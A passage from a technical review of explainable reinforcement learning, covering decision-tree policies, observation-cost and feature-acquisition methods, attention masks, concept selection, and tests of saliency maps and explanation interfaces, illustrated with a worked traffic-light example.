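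VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the network's expected return from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first. In the traffic world, running a red light therefore counts about 20 times as much as a needless stop on a clear road. A small tree with room for one more test can give priority to the first mistake even if the second is several times as common.

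A tree can also need many branches to express a simple rule. Suppose the right action depends on which of two inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, is larger. A linear policy needs only one comparison, but a tree can compare each input only with fixed thresholds, so it approximates the diagonal boundary in steps. If it cuts one input into $n$ equal strips and tests the other input once in each strip, it has $2n$ leaves and chooses the wrong action in $1/(4n)$ of cases. With 20 leaves the error is 2.5 per cent, and halving the error requires twice as many leaves.

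The guarantee about paths applies only to the tree. If the tree only imitates a network that chooses the actions, an investigator still has to test whether the network depends on the same features. If the tree replaces the network, the investigator has to test how much return is lost, especially in rare states.

### Paying for each observation

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) trains decision-tree policies without distillation. The agent has extra actions that reveal whether a feature lies above or below a threshold. Its choices can depend only on what those actions have revealed so far, which makes its policy equivalent to a decision tree.

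Other researchers charge the agent for the observations themselves. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, define the "costed return" as the discounted sum of rewards minus the sum of observation costs. Yin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Active Feature Acquisition*, let the agent choose a set of features to observe at every step. If each feature costs $c$ and the agent buys $n_t$ features at step $t$, the agent maximises

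$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R_t - c\,n_t\big)\right].$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$.

In some versions, the agent can choose only whether to observe the whole state, so its choices show when it needs information but not which features it needs. In *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022), the controller decides at each step whether to observe the state in exchange for a fixed penalty. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021) studied a similar choice in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs in Action-Contingent Noiselessly Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

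The traffic world shows how separate purchases could vary over an episode. Suppose the car keeps track of its own location and knows where the light and the goal are. It can buy the light's colour and information about the other vehicle one at a time, for 0.1 points each. The table follows an efficient car through a 12-step trip on which the other vehicle turns off after the light.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Times it buys the colour | Times it buys the vehicle |
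|---|---|---|---|
| Following the other vehicle | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Waiting at the red light | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing on green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving on alone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole trip | 12 | 4 | 6 |

The car spends 1 point on information, compared with the 2.4 it would spend if it bought both features at every step. Its purchases also show that it ignores the other vehicle at the red light, which can't be seen from the totals in the last row.

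This record depends on the agent acquiring one feature at a time. In the formulation by Yin and colleagues, the agent chooses its whole set of features before it sees any of the new values. At the light, this agent would have to acquire both features whenever the light might have turned green, so it could acquire the same features at red and at green. Its choices would show what it needed given what it already knew, not given the actual colour.

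Even an agent that acquires one feature at a time may acquire more than a minimal set. If the light is green half the time and the road is clear three-quarters of the time, independently, a car that checks the colour first needs 1.5 features on average, and one that checks the road first needs 1.75. An efficient car therefore checks the colour first. At a green light with a blocked road, it checks both features, as the tree does, even though the blocked road alone is enough reason to stop.

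### What a purchase record can hide

If the agent hasn't measured a feature at this step, the feature's current value can't affect the action directly, but the agent may remember an earlier value or infer the current one. Bellinger and colleagues found that their agents shifted during training from measuring the state to estimating it, because this increased their costed return. A driving agent that has learned that a red light lasts three steps could measure the colour once and count. Its action at the next two steps would still depend on the colour, although the record has no measurement for those steps.

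Yin and colleagues encourage this kind of inference by training a network, before the policy, to fill in missing features from the acquired ones and the history of actions. This network learns from complete observations. They tested the method on a bouncing-ball task, where the agent chooses which quarters of the image to see, and on a sepsis treatment simulator, where it chooses which medical tests to order. On both, they report a better balance of reward and acquisition cost than the methods they compared it with. This is evidence that the agent acquires features efficiently overall, but an investigator would still have to check whether it orders the right test at the right moment.

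Penalizing an agent for each observation could encourage causal confusion. If the vehicle ahead always obeys the traffic light in training, a car that just copies that vehicle gets more reward than one that also checks the light, because it avoids the penalty for observing the light's colour. A record of the car's observations would at least reveal the problem, since it would show that the car never checks the light.

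An agent can also skip a feature just because the penalty for observing it is too high. Suppose a feature changes the right action in one decision out of 1,000, and a mistake there loses 20 points. Observing the feature saves an average of 0.02 points per decision. If the penalty is 0.1 points per observation, the agent does better without the feature, even though it is essential in that one decision.

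Yin and colleagues' method assumes that measuring a feature doesn't change the state, which they consider reasonable for non-invasive medical tests. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) addresses measurements that do harm later. In such a task, an agent might avoid a test because of its side effects, even if the result would improve the next decision.

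The inputs an agent chooses to acquire during training are weaker evidence of what its decisions need than the inputs the finished policy acquires. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) distinguishes the observations that help an agent discover good behaviour from those its policy needs when it runs. The two differ in Jong and Stone's two-choice example, where the agent needed a feature to learn but could act optimally without it.

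*Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports that using all sensors at once had the highest possible cost and tracked targets only marginally better than using the most relevant one. But a trained agent won't necessarily choose a sensor that is enough for tracking. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) warns that giving an agent a sensing action doesn't show that it learns to use the action according to its current needs. An investigator can test this by altering a value after the agent requests it and checking whether the agent then acts differently. Giving the agent a feature it didn't request would show whether it was missing something useful.

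### Buying features for a single diagnosis

Researchers have also studied agents that choose which measurements to take for one-off predictions, such as medical diagnoses. In *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (Bernardino, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026), each episode is the diagnosis of one patient. At each step, the agent either takes another measurement or stops. Its only reward comes at the end and equals 1 for a correct diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one, minus a weighted cost for the measurements. The patient doesn't change during the episode, so the state changes only because the agent learns more.

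Bernardino and colleagues train separate estimators for each combination of acquired features, which avoids guessing missing values. Their largest dataset has 56 features, which allow about 72 quadrillion combinations, so they train estimators only for the most promising combinations. They report higher accuracy and simpler policies than earlier methods.

Greedy methods, which acquire the feature with the highest immediate benefit, can miss two features that are useless separately but informative together, like the positions of the two switches that control a staircase lamp. An agent that plans ahead can learn to acquire both. *AFABench* (2025) compares the two approaches to test whether planning ahead is worth the extra computation.

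High confidence doesn't prove that an agent acquired the right features. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) uses a rare disease as an example. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a model can be 99.9 per cent sure that a patient is healthy before any test. Suppose a test detects 99.9 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 50 per cent, so the model is much less confident even though the test was highly informative.

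### Attention over objects

An attention network assigns a weight to each object in a scene and uses the weights to combine information about the objects. Leurent and Mercat (2019) used this design for a driving agent in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*. The agent can handle any number of vehicles, and the order in which they are listed doesn't affect its decisions.

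The network turns the agent's own car into a list of numbers called a query, $q$. It turns each object $j$, including the car itself, into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight of object $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. An object whose key matches the query well gets a high weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network passes on the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j w_j v_j$, from which later layers compute the action.

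Leurent and Mercat plotted these weights to show which vehicles the agent attended to. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists interpretability among the advantages of attention. But a weight measures how much of an object's value goes into the sum, not how much the object affects the action.

A toy network for the car at the traffic light shows the difference. Suppose the term $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is always 0 for the car itself, 1 for the light and 2 for the vehicle ahead. The weights are then 9, 24 and 67 per cent. The car's own value is 0, the light's is +1 for green and −10 for red, and the vehicle's is +1 if it moves and −1 if it stands still. The car goes if the weighted sum is above zero.

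| Light | Vehicle ahead | Weighted sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Moves | 0.91 | Go |
| Green | Stands still | −0.42 | Wait |
| Red | Moves | −1.78 | Wait |
| Red | Stands still | −3.11 | Wait |

This network chooses the right action in all four states with the same weights. At a red light, the vehicle ahead has the highest weight but can't affect the action. The light has a much lower weight, but its large negative value makes the car wait. So finding out what the action depends on still requires an intervention.

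### Switching connections off

Ordinary attention weights can be tiny but are never exactly zero, so every object has some influence on the sum. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, add masks that can switch connections off completely. They note that which inputs are useful, and how many, can change during an episode, which limits methods that select a fixed set.

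Their network divides an image into patches and computes the probability of keeping each connection between two patches. It then draws a 0 or 1 for each connection and multiplies the attention weights by the result before rescaling them. The network has several layers, so information from one patch can reach the output by many routes. If $A$ is the number of open routes and $\mu$ is the largest possible number, training adds the penalty

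$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{A}{\mu}\right)^2\right].$$

With the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty is smallest when 5 per cent of the routes are open.

Horsch and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game and then played 100 new ones. The researchers report that agents with masked attention played the new levels significantly better than both agents with a standard network and agents with an ordinary input mask. The improvement was large in Dodgeball, where the researchers expected the right action to depend on few inputs.

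They attribute this to how the network computes its masks. With an ordinary input mask, whether each part of the image is hidden depends on the whole image, so an unfamiliar background could change the entire mask. In the first layer of their network, whether a connection is open depends only on the two patches it joins. Later layers compute their masks from the output of earlier layers, so those masks also depend on fewer patches when many connections are closed.

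If every route from a patch is closed, the patch contributes nothing to the weighted sums. However, the remaining patches may not be a sufficient set, because whether those routes close depends on the patch's own content. An empty patch of floor might have no open routes, but if a ball appeared there, the network could open one and choose a different action. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because its path can't depend on a feature it doesn't test.

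The number of open routes isn't a reliable measure of how much information a state requires either. The penalty pushes every state towards the same 5 per cent, even if one decision needs a single patch and another needs ten. The network also processes the image before it applies the masks, so details from a hidden patch might reach the policy through neighbouring patches. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the option of masking the raw image first. This would prevent the leak, but the network could still change its mask when the hidden content changes.

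### One set of concepts for the whole task

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose features once and use them in every state. Each feature is a concept, a yes-or-no statement about the state such as "the door is open". A concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions.

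Their algorithm, DRS, compares pairs of recorded states. The distance between two states is the largest difference in expected return for any action:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

If two states have the same answer for every chosen concept, the policy can't tell them apart. DRS chooses a fixed number of concepts to minimise the total distance between such pairs of states. It also tries to separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs whose best actions differ, and lowers this target if no set of concepts can meet it.

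The distance measures value irrelevance, the stricter condition that covers the returns of all actions. In the taxi task before pick-up, DRS would try to separate states with different destinations, even though the best action is the same.

The theory limits how much return the chosen concepts can lose. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between two states that the concepts merge, the loss is at most

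$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This limit is very loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 200 points, but a task that gives between 0 and 1 point per step has a return of at most 100. Raman and colleagues also prove that DRS finds the set with the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, but the proof relies on a constraint that they dropped in the experiments because it was too strict, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the version they tested.

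One alternative to DRS chose concepts at random, another by how much the concepts vary, and a third by how well they explain differences in return. Each method, including DRS, chose a quarter of the available concepts. When the concepts were always accurate, DRS performed best on four of five tasks. It beat the best alternative by 159 per cent on CartPole, 44 per cent on a simulation of insulin treatment, 28 per cent on MiniGrid and 5 per cent on the video game Boxing. It did poorly on Pong.

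In MiniGrid, an agent needs a key to open a door. DRS chose 11 of 44 concepts. On average, eight of these described the agent and its surroundings, one described the key's location, and two described the door. Raman and colleagues point out that the door's location is useful only if the agent can first get the key. But the policy receives all 11 concepts both before and after the agent finds the key. The selection leaves an investigator fewer features to check, but it can't show which of the 11 the policy uses at a given step.

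When the policy receives true yes-or-no answers, the 33 omitted concepts can affect the action only through what the chosen ones reveal about them. This guarantee is weaker when a network estimates the concepts from images, because Raman and colleagues give the policy the network's raw scores instead of rounding them to yes or no. A raw score can carry additional information about the image, so an investigator would have to test whether the policy uses it.

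### Feature weights that change during training

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use attributions to guide training. Their policy stores a collection of representative states and chooses its action in a new state by comparing that state with the stored ones. The similarity of two states is

$$\kappa(s,s') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-s'_i)^2\right),$$

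where the weight $w_i$ comes from the Shapley values of feature $i$. If two states differ by 1 in a single feature, their similarity is 0.37 when the weight is 2 and 0.95 when it is 0.1. A high weight therefore makes it easier for the policy to act differently when that feature changes.

The method recomputes the weights during training, but it uses the same weights to compare any two states, so they do not vary from state to state. It also sets a minimum weight above zero, so it never removes a feature completely.

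The table compares average returns over 10 training runs. The two versions with learned weights differ in whether the Shapley values account for correlations between features. SAC is a standard method that trains neural networks.

| Method | Pendulum (3 inputs) | Two-legged walker | Ant robot (105 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, ignoring correlations | −140 | 279 | 962 |
| Learned weights, using correlations | −142 | 276 | 971 |
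| Uniform weights | −693 | 265 | 957 |
| SAC | −161 | 314 | 3,764 |

Learned weights made a large difference only on the pendulum, the smallest task. On the ant robot they hardly helped, and SAC earned about four times as much reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their similarity-based policy with many inputs.

On the pendulum, the version that ignores correlations initially gave angular velocity more weight than the sine of the angle, but reversed this by the end of training. Li and colleagues explain that the agent first has to learn to swing the pendulum up, and that stabilising its angle matters more later in training. A trained agent also swings the pendulum up before balancing it, but a single set of weights can't show any change in the inputs' importance within an episode.

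The weights influence the policy, unlike attributions computed after training. However, the Shapley values explain the estimated return, not the choice of action, so an investigator still has to test whether the policy relies on a highly weighted feature in a particular state.

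## Can explanations of single decisions be trusted and used?

An explanation of a single decision has to be true of the policy and help a person do something, such as predict the next action or find a fault. Researchers have tested these two requirements mostly on saliency maps, and most of the basic experiments date from 2017 to 2021. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work on these maps used Atari games.

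### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by perturbation, which means altering part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. They blurred a small patch of the current image and ran the network again. Let $u_a$ be the number from which the network computes the probability of action $a$, and $u'_a$ the same number after the blur. The patch's score is

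$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (u_a - u'_a)^2.$$

They repeated this for patches five pixels apart, so an 80-by-80 image needs about 256 blurs. A second map shows how each blur changes the network's estimate of future reward.

The researchers described several changes within a game. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly highlighted the ball as the ball approached. After the agent hit a shot that its opponent couldn't return, the map highlighted the ball instead. In Breakout, they concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, when it starts to dig through one part of the wall.

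These observations fit state-dependent relevance but are weak evidence for it. The Pong network has a memory, and the method blurs only the current image, so the policy could depend on the ball's remembered path even when the ball's score is low. After the winning shot, no action can change the result, so a good decision doesn't need the ball, even if its score is high. The Breakout claim is based on the map for estimated reward, which can't show whether the tunnel affects how the paddle moves.

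A test with a known answer is more convincing. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert from screens with extra pixels at the top. For some networks these pixels encoded the expert's most likely action, and for others they were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. So the method can detect reliance on a feature that reveals the expert's likely action in every state, but the test didn't include a feature that matters only in some states.

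### Scores for the chosen action

The blur score adds up changes for all actions, including those the agent didn't choose. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) instead scored each object by how much the chosen action's expected return drops when the object disappears. Both scores can be high for an input that doesn't affect the choice. In the taxi example, changing the destination before pick-up shifted the return by 7 points for every action, so the destination would get a large score even though the best action stayed the same.

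Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA to avoid this. It first converts expected returns into relative ones:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp Q(s,b)}.$$

If $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ the altered state, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$ measures how much the change weakens $\hat a$ relative to the other actions. SARFA also computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how much the change alters the relative returns of the other actions among themselves. The final score is a harmonic mean:

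$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

The score is low if the change affects all actions equally, because $\Delta p$ is then zero. It also falls when the change mainly rearranges the other actions, because $K$ is then small.

Suppose the chosen action has an expected return of 2 and two others have 1 each. The table shows three possible changes.

| Returns after the change | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score | Does the best action change? |
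|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 | Yes |

SARFA handles the first row well. In each of the other two rows, another action overtakes the chosen one by one point, but the score is lower when the change raises the rival's value than when it lowers the chosen action's value. This suits someone who wants to know what makes a chess move good, but it is less suitable for finding out what the choice depends on, since a policy can change its action for either reason. With only two actions, as in the traffic world, $K$ is always 1 and the difference disappears.

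Puri and colleagues also asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched the players' choices better than the scores from two earlier methods did. However, the chess program may choose the same move as a person for different reasons, so this agreement is not evidence that the map accurately describes the program.

### Testing the story behind a map

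People usually treat a saliency map as more than a list of important pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues turned three such claims into predictions and tested them on agents trained with A2C. They used versions of the games that let them set the position of every object. Moving an object this way produces an ordinary screen, while blurring a patch produces an image the game would never show. One of the games, Amidar, is a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

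| Claim suggested by the maps | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels | Shift the wall and its tunnel sideways, with or without the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency varied with its position |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | The agent's rewards changed, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before |
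| The Amidar agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency hardly varied with distance |

The correlation between changes in reward and changes in the displayed score's saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when it was close, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04.

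Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. That seems right, although the experiments are stronger evidence against the interpretations drawn from the maps than against the maps themselves. The researchers expected a tunnel to be equally salient wherever it was. But if relevance depends on the state, a tunnel could affect the policy's action when it is on the right of the screen and not when it is on the left. The result refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the original map could still be correct for its own frame.

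Altering the displayed score changed the Amidar agent's rewards, so the agent depended on the score, as the maps suggested. But the maps couldn't show how it used the score. For the enemies, a more direct test would be to move one and record whether the agent changes direction.

Later researchers have not made such tests routine. Beylier and colleagues found only two earlier studies that analysed saliency maps of reinforcement-learning agents systematically and quantitatively.

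### Covering and uncovering pixels

Deletion and insertion tests check a map without anyone having to interpret it. A deletion test covers the highest-scoring pixels first, and if the map is accurate, the network's support for its original action should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with the whole image covered and uncovers the highest-scoring pixels first, so support should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of support against the number of pixels uncovered.

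In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran insertion tests on five methods, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They covered the pixels in either black or random colours. They measured both the chosen action's expected return and its advantage over the state's overall value. The table gives the Pac-Man results for two methods and for maps of random numbers. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records the effect on the chosen action's expected return.

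| Output and cover | Occlusion | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Expected return, random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

Under black cover, occlusion is best for the expected return and SARFA is best for the advantage, but both do worse than a random map under random colours. Making the occlusion maps with grey squares instead of black ones raised the Pac-Man score for expected return under random colours to 2.98, but lowered the results under black cover to about the level of a random map.

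A good score in these tests therefore mainly shows that the map and the test alter the image in similar ways. A mostly covered screen is also unlike anything the network saw in training. The SARFA column needs extra caution because the formula for $K$ in Huber and colleagues' appendix differs from the one in *Explain Your Move*.

They also ran a sanity check in which they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and measured how much the map changed. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. The maps from Greydanus's method changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. When they scored only the chosen action instead of all actions, the maps became much more sensitive to that layer. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight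 the wrong input.

### Real switches and noisy scores

A map can also change from one step to the next because of errors in the method. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25 at every step, and the method estimates each score with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. The second feature will then rank first at about 24 per cent of steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, the top-ranked feature will switch about 360 times, although the true scores never change. With the average of 25 separate estimates at each step, the second feature would rank first only about once in 5,000 steps.

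Averaging doesn't help with a method such as blurring, which always gives the same answer for the same image, so its errors show up only when the image changes slightly. Some steps may also be sensitive to any disturbance. Greydanus and colleagues found that shrinking the network's memory by 1 per cent had the largest effect just before the ball hit the paddle, but acknowledged that any other change might also have its largest effect then. A feature's score can therefore rise at such a moment without the feature becoming more important than the others.

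Suppose the attribution maps highlight the vehicle ahead at step 12, when the light is green, but not at step 11, when it is red. An investigator can check such a claimed switch by repeating the attribution in nearly identical states and then intervening.

1. Make several slightly different versions of both states, for example by moving a distant building by a pixel, and recompute the scores. If the scores vary as much within a step as between the two steps, the switch may be noise.
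2. Change what the vehicle ahead is doing at both steps. If the switch is real, the car's action changes at step 12 but not at step 11.
3. Go back to step 11, turn only the light green, and change the vehicle again. If the action now changes, the light is what makes the vehicle relevant.

Step 2 matters most. Scores can vary between similar states for good reasons, as they did for the car that brakes at a critical distance, and consistent scores can still be wrong. The investigator should also change features in pairs, because when the light is red and the road is blocked, changing only one of them doesn't affect the action.

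### Do the maps help people?

An accurate map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on pixels that revealed the expert's action. The share of students who correctly picked the other agent as more robust rose from 35.5 per cent (11 students) without maps to 58.1 per cent (18 students) with them. But everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the agents a second time.

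Results are weaker when people have to predict what an agent will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, people could match object saliency maps to the right game scenes fairly well, but plain screenshots were just as helpful for predicting Pac-Man's behaviour.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players, showing each puzzle with one of three kinds of map or with none.

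| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points, while the other two maps lowered it. The paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no map, but players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with it as with no map. The study measures whether a map gives a good hint about the puzzle, and a player could benefit from the hint without learning anything about how the chess program chooses its moves.

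Reward bars explain a decision through its expected rewards instead of its inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) splits each action's expected return by reward type and draws a bar for each type. If a car at a red light waits three steps and needs six more to reach the goal, the bars for waiting are +10 for crossing, +10 for the goal and −9 for the time taken. Running the light has a bar of −10 for the violation. The bars show this trade-off, but they can't show whether the car is responding to the light's colour or to the vehicle ahead, so the paper also computes a saliency map for each bar.

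*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that reward bars helped people understand the agent. It also describes a 2021 study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues that combined saliency maps with summaries of an agent's behaviour in selected states and found the maps inadequate. One reason it gives for preferring reward bars is that the agent chooses its action from the numbers they show, whereas a saliency map is reconstructed afterwards. This advantage applies only to agents trained to predict each type of reward separately.

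### Asking for an explanation

A person can avoid a flood of explanations by asking for them only when needed. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built an interface called PolicyExplainer that answers three kinds of question using a decision tree fitted to the policy:

- For "why this action?", it gives the conditions on the tree's path for the current state.
- For "why not that one?", it compares this path with the path for the nearest state in which the policy takes the other action.
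- For "when does it take this action?", it gives the three paths that cover the most states.

The trees matched the policies in at least 99 per cent of cases on a taxi task, a box-stacking robot and a simulation of HIV treatment. Ten computer science students and three experts in HIV and vaccine research tried the interface. Mishra and colleagues report that it promoted trust and understanding better than text explanations did. However, ten students is a small sample, and more trust is an improvement only if the explanations are correct.

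Language models have since made such questions easier to ask. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several copies of a language model to choose an explanation method, run it and describe the result in words. The example policy controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. To score the policy's six inputs, the system uses an approximate Shapley method. In one state, the first pump's voltage depended mostly on the error in the second tank's level, and the second pump's voltage depended mostly on the error in the first tank's level.

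The main measurement was whether the system chose the right method for a question. On 90 example questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 97.5 per cent of the time with a few worked examples and 96.6 per cent without. The smallest model tested scored 88.7 per cent with them and 85.0 per cent without. The system can also write code for an alternative policy, such as a simple on–off controller, and simulate what it would do. There were fewer failures when a second copy of the model diagnosed errors in this code.

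These figures don't measure whether the explanations are true or useful. Kim and colleagues judged the wording from examples instead of testing it on users. They also instructed the language model to relate each result to the physics of the tanks. That makes an answer easier to follow, but it could lead the model to give a sensible physical reason for a policy that relies on the wrong input. Simulating different actions wouldn't expose this error, because it shows what another action would lead to, not which input caused the action taken.

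In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), the agent chooses which saliency masks to show by predicting what an observer would conclude from them. In examples from a tunnel-navigation task, it highlighted obstacles and the regions that gave it rewards. It left out other regions because highlighting them would have suggested a different goal. Choosing masks this way could prevent misunderstandings, but it might also leave out an input that the policy uses if showing that input would confuse the observer. The published results are preliminary and don't measure what people concluded from the masks.

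### Which states to explain

Explaining every step takes a long time. Huber and colleagues limited each method to three seconds per map, so a game of 2,000 frames would take up to 100 minutes to explain. A person who spent ten seconds on each map would need about five and a half hours to read them all.

PolicyExplainer ranks states by how much the choice of action matters:

$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_a Q(s,a),$$

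where $N$ is the number of actions. At the red light in the last example, waiting is worth 11 points and running the light about −10, so $C$ is about 10.5. On an open road, where an unnecessary stop loses one point, $C$ is 0.5. The ranking therefore puts the red light first. ReCCoVER's critical states, just before a large reward, are another option. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that select states the agent visits unusually often or rarely, and states in which it is very confident or undecided.

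*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) argues that explanations of single actions can be informative in critical states but may fail to convey the agent's overall strategy. The HIGHLIGHTS method addresses this by showing each important state with the steps around it, and a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also requires the selected states to differ from one another. Huber and colleagues tested whether ranking 28 settings of a saliency method on ten Pac-Man states selected this way gave the same order as ranking them on all 1,000 states. The selected states reproduced the full ranking better than random states only when the required difference was very large, and worse when it was small. Important states are often nearly identical, so a summary can easily explain the same decision repeatedly.

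*TREX* explains stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. It cuts runs into overlapping 20-step segments and groups similar ones. For each group, it then trains a new policy without those segments to see how the rewards change. This gives a handful of explanations for a run of up to 500 steps, but they show which behaviour affects which reward and don't identify the inputs the policy uses. A 20-step segment could also include both a red and a green light, which would hide the change in relevance between them.

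An investigator could instead explain one state from each stretch in which the same inputs matter, plus the states just before and after each change. The 12-step trip in the traffic world would need about four explanations, for following the other vehicle, waiting, crossing and driving on alone. This saves reading time but not computing time, because a program still has to find the changes.

The investigator needs a random sample of steps to estimate how often the explanations are wrong, because selected states aren't typical of the whole run. If an explanation method fails the intervention test at 1 per cent of steps, checking 300 random steps gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Any sample from recorded runs will still miss situations that never occurred in them, such as the vehicle ahead driving through a red light.
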